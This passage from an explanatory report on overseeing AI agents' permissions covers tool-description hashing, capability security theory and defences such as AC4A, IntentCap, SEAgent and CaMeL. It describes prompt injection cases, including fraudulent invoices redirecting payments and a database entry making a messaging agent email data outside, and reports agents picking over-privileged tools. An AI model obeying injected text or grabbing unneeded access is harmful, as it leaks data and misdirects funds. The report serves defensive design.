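Recording a hash of the store's contents would not help much. A store that changes every hour would produce 8,760 hashes a year, almost all reflecting harmless invoices, and a hash of the whole store doesn't show which document is new. The effects of a malicious document can also appear long after it is added. Chu describes a malicious document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and influences an unrelated session weeks later.

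### Hashing the tool descriptions

One response is to record a hash of each tool's description, as AgentRiskBOM and the sample entry do. Each time the host (the application that runs the agent) receives a tool list from a server, it hashes every tool's name, description and input specification and compares the results with the hashes in the entry. It withholds any new or altered tool from the model until someone has reviewed it.

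This would stop the tool that forwards mailboxes and catch a server that rewrites a description to manipulate the agent. As Chu points out, a malicious tool server can hide commands in its descriptions, and the agent can't tell it from a legitimate server.

A server may show different tools to different users, so a single hash of the whole tool list could change merely because another employee logged in. Hashing each tool separately avoids this. The host should also check the same copy of the list that it gives to the model, since a malicious server could send a harmless list to a separate scanner. Even with both measures, correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's description would trigger a review.

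Description hashes don't detect the secret copying of messages, because the description of "send message" hasn't changed. The company could avoid the problem by running a fixed version of the server on its own computers, where it can hash the program. That works for a server that converts documents, for example, but less well for payments, because a payments server on the company's own machine would still have to call a bank or card company, whose software the company can't inspect.

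For retrieval stores, a better approach is to record the rules for adding documents. AgentRiskBOM has labels for how far to trust each source, so an entry could show that anyone who emails an invoice can add it to the store. The company could then require a person to confirm new bank details. It could also log a hash of each document the agent reads. The log wouldn't prevent fraud, but it would let the company find every payment that relied on a false invoice.

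### Lists made while the software runs

Another approach is to make the list during the run. Radanliev and colleagues call their version an "agentic AIBOM", where "agentic" refers to the three rule-based programs that make the list. They tested it on data-analysis jobs, not on AI agents.

The first program records the installed software before a job starts. The second tracks which components the job loads as it runs. The third uses this evidence to assess whether a known flaw matters, for instance by checking whether the job ever ran the faulty code. The system takes snapshots at the start, after the job has assembled its components, and just before it writes its results, then merges them into one list. If more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash, a person has to decide what to do.

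To test the lists, the researchers used them to rebuild the original software environment and rerun each job. Overall, 98.6% of the results matched, compared with 87.4% for ReproZip, the best of three older tools. This score includes judgements about security flaws, which the older tools were not designed to make. For rebuilding the environment alone, the scores were closer, at 100% and 94.7%. The system used about 4% of the processor's capacity. When the researchers switched off the second program, the list missed components that loaded late, which is the kind of omission that matters most for agents.

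The same idea could work for the purchasing agent. Its host could save a new list whenever the agent attaches a server, receives a changed tool list or starts a sub-agent. By noon the company would have a dated list for each of the morning's configurations. If it later learned that the mailbox tool was malicious, it could find the purchases the agent made while the tool was available. However, saving a list only records a change. To prevent harm, the host would have to check the list before letting the agent use the new part.

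Runtime lists also don't show what happens inside a remote server. The second program in Radanliev and colleagues' system detects components as they load on the machine it monitors, but a remote tool server loads nothing on that machine. The purchasing agent's log would show a sent message and the server's delivery confirmation, just as it did before the secret copying began. To learn about the copying, the company would need information from the server's operator, for example through a contract that requires notice of changes and lets an auditor inspect the server.

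## Permissions, capabilities and authority

A company can't inspect a remote tool server, but it can decide which servers its agent may call and what the agent may ask them to do. An overseer could therefore use an agent's set of permissions as the unit of registration and require a new entry whenever the set changes. AgentRiskBOM already has fields for permissions. Whether permissions are a good unit of registration depends on how well an overseer can judge from a list of them what harm an agent could do. Computer scientists have studied that question since the 1960s, when many people began running programs on the same machine.

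### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) sets out permissions in a table called the access matrix. Each row represents a subject (a program or user that acts), and each column represents an object (anything the system must protect). Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object. A subject can also be an object, because one program may call or stop another.

After the purchasing agent has started its sub-agent and attached the payments server, part of the matrix might look like this.

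| | Supplier contracts | Mail server | Payments server | Company bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | read | call | call | none |
| Sub-agent | none | call | none | none |
| Payments server | none | none | none | pay |

The agent has no permission on the bank account. It can only call the payments server, which uses its own credentials to pay from the account.

### Access lists and capabilities

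Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones. A system that stores them by column keeps an access control list with each resource, naming the subjects that may use it. The bank account's list would contain only the payments server. A system that stores them by row gives each program its own list of capabilities. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces this design to 1966 work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

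In security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. AI researchers often use the word differently, to mean what a model is able to do. In the security sense, a ten-line script may hold a capability that lets it empty a bank account, while a model able to plan an elaborate fraud may hold no capability for any account.

Access lists and capability lists record the same cells of the access matrix, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two designs are equivalent only if the matrix never changes. An access list has to name its subjects, and keeping the names current is hard when subjects come and go every few minutes. Access lists therefore usually name user accounts rather than individual programs, so every program an employee runs has all of that employee's rights. A capability list belongs to one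 running program and can disappear with it, which suits a short-lived sub-agent much better.

The two designs also differ in how a program asks for a resource. With access lists, the program names the resource, and the system checks whether the account may use it. The program never chooses which of its rights to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. The command "cat" can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, and needs no other access. An agent that logs in as an employee resembles "cp", while an agent that receives only one invoice and one place to put its answer resembles "cat".

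### Passing on, narrowing and withdrawing a right

When the purchasing agent lets its sub-agent use the mail server, it delegates a right. In Lampson's matrix, each right can carry a copy flag. A subject may pass on a right only if its own copy has the flag, and it can leave the flag off the recipient's copy. Without the flag, the sub-agent could send mail but not pass on that right. Lampson added the flag because a faulty subordinate program could otherwise give away access freely.

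In most capability systems, a program can pass a right to a second program only if it holds a capability for the resource and another for the second program. A group of programs with no connection to outside programs therefore can't pass its rights to them.

This works only if the system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data. Many agent credentials are just strings of characters, and an agent that can read its own key can email it to anyone. To prevent this, the agent's host can hold the key and attach it to approved calls, so that the key never appears in the text the model reads.

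The agent may also want to delegate less authority than it has. It can give the sub-agent a capability for a small intermediate program instead of one for the mail server. The program forwards messages to the server only if they are addressed to one of three chair suppliers.

The same arrangement lets the agent withdraw a right later. Miller and Shapiro describe a pattern that David Redell published in 1974, in which the intermediate program, or forwarder, has an off switch. The agent keeps the switch and gives the sub-agent the forwarder. When the agent turns the forwarder off, the sub-agent still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the mail server. Anyone to whom the sub-agent has passed the forwarder also loses access.

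### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The accident involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

1. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It recorded statistics in a file there called STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in SYSX.
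2. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. SYSX also contained a file called BILL, which held Tymshare's billing records.
4. A user ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite BILL. The billing records were lost.

The compiler was a deputy, acting for both the user and Tymshare. Each had given it some authority, and it could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

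The obvious fixes all had problems. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have good reason to put files there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX had other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

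With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL couldn't supply one. The compiler wouldn't need to check any names, because the token identifying the file would also carry the right to write to it.

Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written. It became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler its new permission. That change would have appeared in a register of permissions, but not in one that required a new entry only when a program's code changed.

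A payments server can make the compiler's mistake. Suppose it works for several agents and can pay from either the office budget or the payroll account. The purchasing agent names payroll as the account to charge for the chairs. If the server checks only its own permission to use that account, it pays for the chairs from payroll. If the agent instead had to supply a capability for the account, it could supply only the one for the office budget.

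An agent is also a deputy, because it acts for its user while reading text from strangers. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls agents built on language models "confused deputies by construction". Capabilities solve only part of this problem. In Hardy's compiler, the code fixed which file belonged to which task, but a fraudulent email can persuade the purchasing agent to pay a false supplier. The agent then uses the correct capability, the one for the office budget, on the wrong person's instructions.

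### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions cover what it may do to objects it can reach directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects that other programs bring about on its behalf. If Alice has permission to read a password file and sends copies to Bob, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission.

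In the matrix above, the purchasing agent has permission to call the payments server but not to use the bank account. Its authority depends on what the server does with a call. If the server pays any account the agent names, the agent can send the company's money to anyone. A person has to approve payments above $1,000, but fifty payments of $1,000 would move $50,000 without approval. If the server instead pays only suppliers under contract and stops at $5,000 a day, the agent has much less authority, even though its row in the matrix is the same.

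This makes permission lists unreliable in an investigation. Miller and Shapiro discuss a 1984 proposal by Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert to give security officers a list of every subject with permission to access a compromised object. Such a list omits anyone with access through a forwarder. Careful people use forwarders to limit what they delegate, so the list can be misleading even if nobody has done anything wrong. If money disappeared from the company's bank account, the account's list would include the payments server but none of the agents that call it.

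A list of permissions can also overstate what an agent can do. After the purchasing agent switches off the forwarder, the sub-agent's row still contains a permission to call it, although the sub-agent can no longer send mail.

### Permissions that combine

Two permissions can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to read the company's private mail and request web pages. It can then copy a sentence from an email into the web address it requests, and the site's owner can read the sentence in the site's logs. The agent needs the first permission to get the text and the second to send it outside the company. A malicious email could instruct the agent to leak text this way.

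Information can move between subjects without changing any cell in the access matrix. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) therefore uses separate rules for the movement of rights and the movement of information. Under one information rule, a subject that can read one thing and write to another can carry information from the first to the second. Under another, information can pass between two subjects if one can write to an object that the other can read. Giving the read permission to one agent and the write permission to another therefore offers no protection if the agents share a memory.

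An overseer who reviews permissions one at a time will miss these combinations. When all ten servers and four stores are attached to the purchasing agent, there are 91 pairs to check, and some dangers arise only when three are combined. Labels like Hao and Tan's make leaks easier to check for, because an agent can leak only if it has at least one permission that brings in private data and one that sends data out. Other combinations are harder to anticipate. Iyer and Babu assign each tool a risk level but acknowledge that these levels don't capture tools that become dangerous only when used in sequence.

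### Whether a right can leak

Programs can also change the matrix by passing on rights and starting other programs. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether there is a general way to predict where a right could end up.

Their model has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then carries out a fixed series of operations. The six possible operations are adding or deleting a right in a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing a file might check that Alice owns it and then add "read" to Bob's cell for that file.

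A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. By this definition, Alice leaks a right when she shares a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether it is safe. The test then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right among themselves.

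Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to imitate any Turing machine with an access matrix.

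- Each square of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- The symbol in a square becomes a right that its subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the head's position.
- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Take the rule "in state *q*, reading *X*, write *Y*, move right and enter state *p*". Its command checks for *q* and *X*, deletes both, adds *Y* in the same cell and adds *p* to the next subject's cell.
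- If the head moves beyond the last square used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right leaks could therefore always decide whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The proof depends on creating new subjects, because the tape must be able to grow without limit. If no command can create anything, the matrix can take only a finite number of forms, and a computer could in principle check them all. But even 10 subjects, 20 objects and 5 rights give 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 places where a right is either present or absent, and so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues showed that even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate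 amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Real computers also have limited memory, so the question is decidable for them, but it is still hard.

The question is decidable if every command performs just one operation, even when commands can create subjects and objects. A command can't both create a subject and give it rights, so the system can't link each new subject to the one before it, which the imitation tape requires. Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems are unrealistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is and supplied a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

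The safety question is undecidable even for systems whose commands can't delete anything, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Harrison and Ruzzo considered such systems in 1978.

The theorem shows that no single method can determine for every system whether a right can leak, and that for some sets of rules no method works for every starting matrix. Other sets of rules are easy to analyse. Miller and Shapiro warn that people often misread the theorem as meaning that nobody can ever determine whether a right can leak. A platform has the features the proof uses if its agents can start sub-agents, give them rights in the same step and make further grants depend on those rights. Such a platform isn't necessarily undecidable, but its designers can't assume that an automatic check will always reach an answer.

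### Take-grant systems

Researchers responded to the theorem by looking for useful systems in which the question can be answered. The best-known result is the take-grant model. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes it as a graph with arrows from each holder of a right to the thing the right covers. The graph can change in only four ways.

| Rule | What a subject A can do |
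|---|---|
| Take | If A has the "take" right over B, A can copy any of B's rights for itself |
| Grant | If A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A holds |
| Create | A can create a subject or object and have any rights over it |
| Remove | A can give up its own rights |

When every item in the graph is a subject, A can acquire a right over a resource if and only if some subject already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects A to that subject. The arrows can point in either direction.

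If two agents cooperate, rights can pass between them in either direction, whichever one has the take right over the other. Suppose the purchasing agent has the take right over its sub-agent, and the sub-agent has no rights over the agent. By cooperating, they can still pass the right to call the payments server from the agent to the sub-agent.

1. The sub-agent creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
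2. The agent takes the grant right over the folder from the sub-agent.
3. The agent grants the folder its right to call the payments server.
4. The sub-agent takes that right from the folder.

To apply the test, a program follows the arrows outward from A and checks whether it reaches a holder of the right. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Lipton and Snyder (1977) published a method of this kind in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. When the graph also contains passive objects such as files, the test still takes linear time, but only certain patterns of arrows count, because a file can't take or grant anything itself.

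Bishop emphasises that the test stays linear even though subjects in a take-grant system can create any number of new subjects and objects. Each new subject or object is initially connected only to its creator, so creation can't join two previously unconnected groups. Take-grant systems therefore avoid the 1976 result by limiting how rights move, without limiting how many sub-agents an agent may start.

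Snyder also analysed thefts, in which a subject acquires a right even though none of the right's original owners grants it. The owners may still help by accident, for example by granting another right that makes the theft possible. For any right that can spread, Snyder's method gives the smallest number of subjects that must take part in spreading it. An overseer could use that number to set priorities, since a leak that needs one compromised agent is more urgent than one that needs five.

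The model is pessimistic because it assumes that every subject will help spread a right, except the right's owners when the test is for theft. If take or grant arrows connect all of a company's agents, the test will show that any of them could acquire almost anything, but it is more informative when the company keeps groups of agents apart. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* extended the model, used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and described how to fix them.

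### What a register of permissions can bound

An entry that lists an agent's current permissions records one row of the matrix at one moment. To predict how that row could change, an overseer also needs the rules for passing on rights and creating subjects. Under some rules, the overseer can learn very little from the current row about what it could become, and the 1976 theorem shows that adding the rules to the entry won't always help.

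One entry can cover an agent and all its sub-agents if a sub-agent may receive only permissions that its parent holds, and no agent may gain a permission in any other way without a new entry. No sub-agent can then have more permissions than the purchasing agent, however many levels down it is. The overseer can therefore register one permission ceiling, the largest set of permissions the purchasing agent may ever hold, without adding a separate entry for each sub-agent, even one that exists for only four minutes.

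Changes that warrant a new entry also alter an agent's permissions more often than its model or purpose. If the permission ceiling doesn't include the payments server, attaching that server requires a new entry, but adding a paid invoice to a store the agent can already read doesn't.

The mailbox tool shows why the wording of a permission matters. If the agent may "call the mail server", that permission covers any tool the server's operator adds, and the agent's authority grows while its entry stays the same. If the agent may call only "read message" and "send message", it needs a new permission for the forwarding tool. Neither wording helps if the operator secretly changes what "send message" does.

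A permission ceiling doesn't limit authority, because the payments server may still do things for the agent that the agent can't do directly. An overseer can estimate the agent's authority better by registering the servers' own permissions and tracing the connections from the agent to each server and on to what the server can reach. Miller and Shapiro explain that this analysis can reliably rule out an effect, but can otherwise show only that the effect may be possible. If no chain of connections leads from the purchasing agent to the payroll account, the agent can't cause a payment from it through the registered system. But the agent can email anyone, and the recipients can do many things themselves, so the analysis can't rule out many of the agent's possible effects.

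If an overseer is unsure whether an agent can take an action, ruling it out requires knowing how some program in the chain behaves, for instance that the payments server rejects payments to any account not on a fixed list of suppliers. The server's limits are therefore as important to record as the agent's permissions. A change to the supplier list or the daily limit could then require a new entry even if the agent's own row stays the same.

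The right permissions also depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent first to comment on a bug report and then to summarise it. Only the first task requires write access to the comment box. They call for languages that let a program work out how each added permission changes what the agent may do overall. Such a language would have to restrict how agents create sub-agents and pass on rights, or the program might never reach an answer.

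## Limiting what agents may do, task by task

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Phone apps can come fairly close to this because a developer builds each app for a fixed set of jobs and declares the permissions it needs, and anyone with the code can check the declaration. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program to check. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and somebody has to work out the permissions from that description.

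Task descriptions leave out much of what an agent may and may not do. An employee who asks an agent for forty desk chairs doesn't say which supplier it may pay or which invoices it may read. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting. The agent might do this by deleting other events.

The task can also change during the work, because an agent may act on text it reads. This is often useful, as when an agent summarising a bug report learns that the report depends on a second one and summarises both. But an attacker can exploit the same behaviour by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the two cases differ in who supplied the new instruction and how far it changes the task. Fixed permissions may prevent useful extra work, but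 if permissions change with the agent's plan, an attacker who changes the plan also gets the permissions for it.

### How much privilege agents have to spare

Excess privilege is the gap between the permissions an agent holds and those its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the user can reach 50 repositories, it holds about 2,000 permissions (40 tools in each of 50 repositories) for a task that needs two.

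Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured only one side of this gap. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, they scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers from an online marketplace to find functions that access sensitive resources.

| Resource | Servers that use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System (such as starting other programs) | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
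| Memory | 25 | 1% |

These figures show what the servers' code can do, but not whether it needs to. A web search server has to use the network, for example. Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers take more risks, citing 1,837 sensitive calls by servers with at most 10 GitHub stars. They seem to have misread their own table. Its totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers studied, so the 1,837 is almost certainly a count of servers, not calls. If so, the table shows the opposite pattern, with 45% of the least popular servers using system functions, compared with 91% (43 of 47) of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars.

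Unneeded permissions matter more if agents use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of scenarios in which a weaker tool is enough but a more powerful one is also available. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents on this benchmark chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. Agents did so more often after a weaker tool had temporarily failed.

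Telling agents how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. But most models still moved to the powerful tool after trying the standard ones, so a firm limit has to come from outside the model.

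### Checking calls and hiding tools

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, checks each call against the permissions a user has granted. An application arranges its resources in a tree, and a permission combines a place in the tree with an action such as "read". If the purchasing agent's invoice store is organized by supplier, then year, then month, permission to read one supplier's invoices for 2026 covers every month of that year.

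Now the agent asks for that supplier's invoices from November 2025 to January 2026. The application provides a function that works out which permissions the call needs, in this case read access to all three months. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted, which leaves November and December, so it refuses the call and can tell the user exactly which permissions are missing. The check depends on the application's function being correct. If the function lists only January for a call that also reads February, AC4A will let the agent read February without checking for that permission.

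AC4A treats web pages in a similar way. A settings file links parts of a page to resources, and before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides any part the agent doesn't have permission for. Parts that the file doesn't mention stay visible. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system in case studies with GPT-5.4-mini, including a flight booking, but don't report how often AC4A blocked attacks or the agent completed its tasks.

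Risk-aware gating, a design by Iyer and Babu, hides whole tools until the agent needs them. Each tool has a record of the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A program searches for the lowest-scoring route from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the next tool on that route. Each step adds 1 to a route's score, plus a risk penalty. The penalty is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk, multiplied by a factor that is 2 by default. A one-step route with a high-risk tool therefore scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the program chooses a route of eight low-risk steps, which scores 8, over it.

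A risky tool also stays hidden from the agent until a trusted step establishes that the agent may use it. For example, the payments tool appears only after someone has confirmed the payment. Before then, instructions in an email can't make the agent call it. But after the confirmation, nothing in the design stops the agent from paying the wrong account.

### Following information back to its source

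A payment to a fraudster can be the same kind of call, with the same permission, as a payment to a supplier. The difference is where the account number came from, which three other designs track.

IntentCap, the system Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) present in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, restricts which source may fill in each part of an action. The sources are the user's request, workflow instructions, the tool's specification, and what the agent finds while running. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the body of the issue, but only the user may supply the repository's name.

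A language model drafts a lease, which is a short-lived permission for a specific action. A lease for reporting an issue, for example, expires after one use. A fixed program that contains no model then checks that each part of the lease came from the right source and that the lease allows nothing beyond the user's request. Hidden text in a PDF may fool the model into drafting a lease for an attacker's repository, but the program refuses it because no words in the user's request match that repository.

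This works less well for the purchasing agent, because the employee who wants chairs hasn't named a supplier and the agent has to find one. Under IntentCap, the employee would probably have to approve the supplier or give a rule for choosing one from an approved list.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks information as it moves through several agents. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that the agents can't change. Every tool, agent and document store has labels for attributes such as trustworthiness and sensitivity, which a language model proposes and a person corrects. As the agents work, SEAgent records each call, reply and message as an arrow in a graph, and it checks the graph against the rules before each new tool call. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside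 source to a tool that makes sensitive changes. Because a path can run through several agents, the rule also catches confused deputies.

Web search is an untrusted outside source and payment is a sensitive change, so this rule would stop the purchasing agent from paying for chairs it found online. The company could change the rule so that SEAgent asks a person instead of blocking the payment.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps.

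1. The first model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that carries out the task.
2. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, it passes the text to the second model, which has no tools and returns only a value, such as a price.
3. The software that runs the program tags every value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these tags against the company's policies.

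CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but unlike Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant access to a resource. In this design, a malicious email can change a price but can't add a step to the program. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it starts, for example that an approval comes before every payment, so a bad plan fails before the agent calls any tools.

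The protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent worked with a database agent and a messaging agent, all running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans. However, the coordinator included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the text as a request from its user, so the agent sent the email too. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes such text to the next agent separately from the instruction, so that the planning model never reads it.

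### What the tests found

Only some of these designs have figures for both safety and usefulness, and the tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Design | Harmful actions | Completed work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% (MultiAgentDojo) | Task success fell by 21.6 points (AssetOpsBench) |
| SEAgent | Attack success fell from 39.14% to 0% (AgentDojo) | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% (API-Bank, with its memory component) |
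| Risk-aware gating | High-risk calls under attack fell from 25% to 0% (RiskGate) | No loss on tasks that needed a high-risk tool |
| IntentCap | Checker accepted none of the unsafe actions in 3,746 recorded events | Passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions |

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Fable 5, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash Lite). The average fall in attacks came almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which attacks succeeded 36.1% and 24.6% of the time without CaMeL. Without it, attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5. These two models, the strongest tested, still lost 13.4 points of task success with CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

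The benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, so these results don't show that strong models can do without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model. Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any data, so the agent can't add a step if a reply reveals the need for one. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's policies, so the figures measure the effect of separating planning from data, not the effect of CaMeL's tags.

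SEAgent was tested on separate benchmarks for attacks and ordinary work, so its results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks it would still complete. On API-Bank, its performance on tasks that need two tools drops from 74% to 50%, which is more than its average loss. In a version of the test without the memory component, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both involving Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

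Iyer and Babu tested gating with three Claude models, three Amazon Nova models and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model made high-risk calls in exactly 25% of trials under an older filter that ignores risk, and in none under gating. Results this uniform show that the test measures the filter and reveals little about the models. The tasks were synthetic, with 100 simulated tools. Iyer and Babu also show that the protection collapses when attackers can forge a confirmation.

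Zheng and colleagues tested IntentCap by replaying recorded events from four benchmarks through its checker, and left testing attacks on a complete running agent to later work. The test does support their main idea, because when they merged the four sources into one, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused.

### Permissions that expire and cost something

All these designs leave open how much access an agent may have at once, and for how long. To address this, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege" in October 2026. An agent starts each task with a small baseline of permissions and can lease more, up to an "envelope" set by its owner. The envelope is a permission ceiling, but they use "ceiling" to mean a list of permission combinations that no agent may hold in one session.

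The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside, because with all three a malicious email can make the agent leak secrets. A session keeps each of these properties even after the lease that introduced it expires, since the agent may retain what it read.

Every extra permission has a cost per minute, which the agent pays from a budget that refills over time. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost is

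cost per minute = (total power of the extra permissions) ÷ (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Reading has a power of 1 and writing 3. Suppose an agent has seen untrusted text, so that *φ* is 1/3. Reading one public repository's code costs 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also asks to write there, which opens an outside channel, the power becomes 4 and *φ* becomes 2/3, so the cost rises to 12. A request that would complete the combination fails whatever the budget.

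In a simulation, a malicious instruction makes an agent request one private repository after another. It gets access to eight before the budget runs low, and the system soon withdraws access to them all. When the agent tries to publish what it has read, the ban on combining private reading with publishing stops it. With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, an agent can hold at most the equivalent of 15 extra read permissions for a full hour, unless its owner adds to the budget. The budget limits exposure more than harm, because an agent can make a harmful payment in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that irreversible actions should need approval each time or be forbidden.

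They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on real agents. The ban would also block ordinary work. To order chairs, the purchasing agent reads confidential contracts and emails from strangers, and sends money out of the company. The agent would need an exception from its owner, or a safe way to pass cleaned-up information from one session to another.

### What a register can hold

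The register can hold the ceiling and the rule for granting leases, since both may stay the same for months. The leases themselves are too numerous and short-lived to register, but a log can hold them. If each of the purchasing agent's 500 monthly purchases takes a dozen tool calls, and each call has its own lease, the agent uses 6,000 leases a month, most of which last seconds.

| In the register | In the log for 5 October |
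|---|---|
| The sub-agent may only read and send mail | 10:15, sub-agent leases mail for 20 minutes |
| The only mail tools are "read message" and "send message" | 11:05, host refuses the new forwarding tool |
| The head of procurement approves suppliers who have no contract | 11:40, head of procurement approves a chair supplier |
| Payments come from the office budget, up to $5,000 a day | 11:42, agent leases one payment of $900 to that supplier |

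An overseer can have a program flag any lease in the log that exceeds the ceiling or breaks the rule, so no one has to read 6,000 lines. The log also helps after an accident. IntentCap records the sources behind every decision, so an investigator could learn whether an account number came from a contract or from an email.

The entry needs to include the rule because two agents with the same ceiling can behave very differently. AC4A offers four settings for what happens after a refusal. In one, the agent asks the user for permission. In another, called "YOLO", a language model grants any missing permission and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this setting isn't secure.

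Exceptions can gradually change the rules an agent works under. When SEAgent asks a user about a blocked action, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent rule. After fifty such answers, the agent's rules may be quite different from those in the register. The company should copy permanent exceptions into the register entry and leave one-time approvals in the log.

A ceiling also has to cover every route by which the agent can act. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding of their assumptions. If a tool server keeps its own bank password, a program that issues leases can't account for what the server does with it.

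### Command lines and browsers

A command line gives an agent the broadest access. An agent that can type commands can use any program on the machine, read any file its account can open and, unless something blocks it, send data anywhere. The single permission "may run commands" therefore covers nearly everything the account can do.

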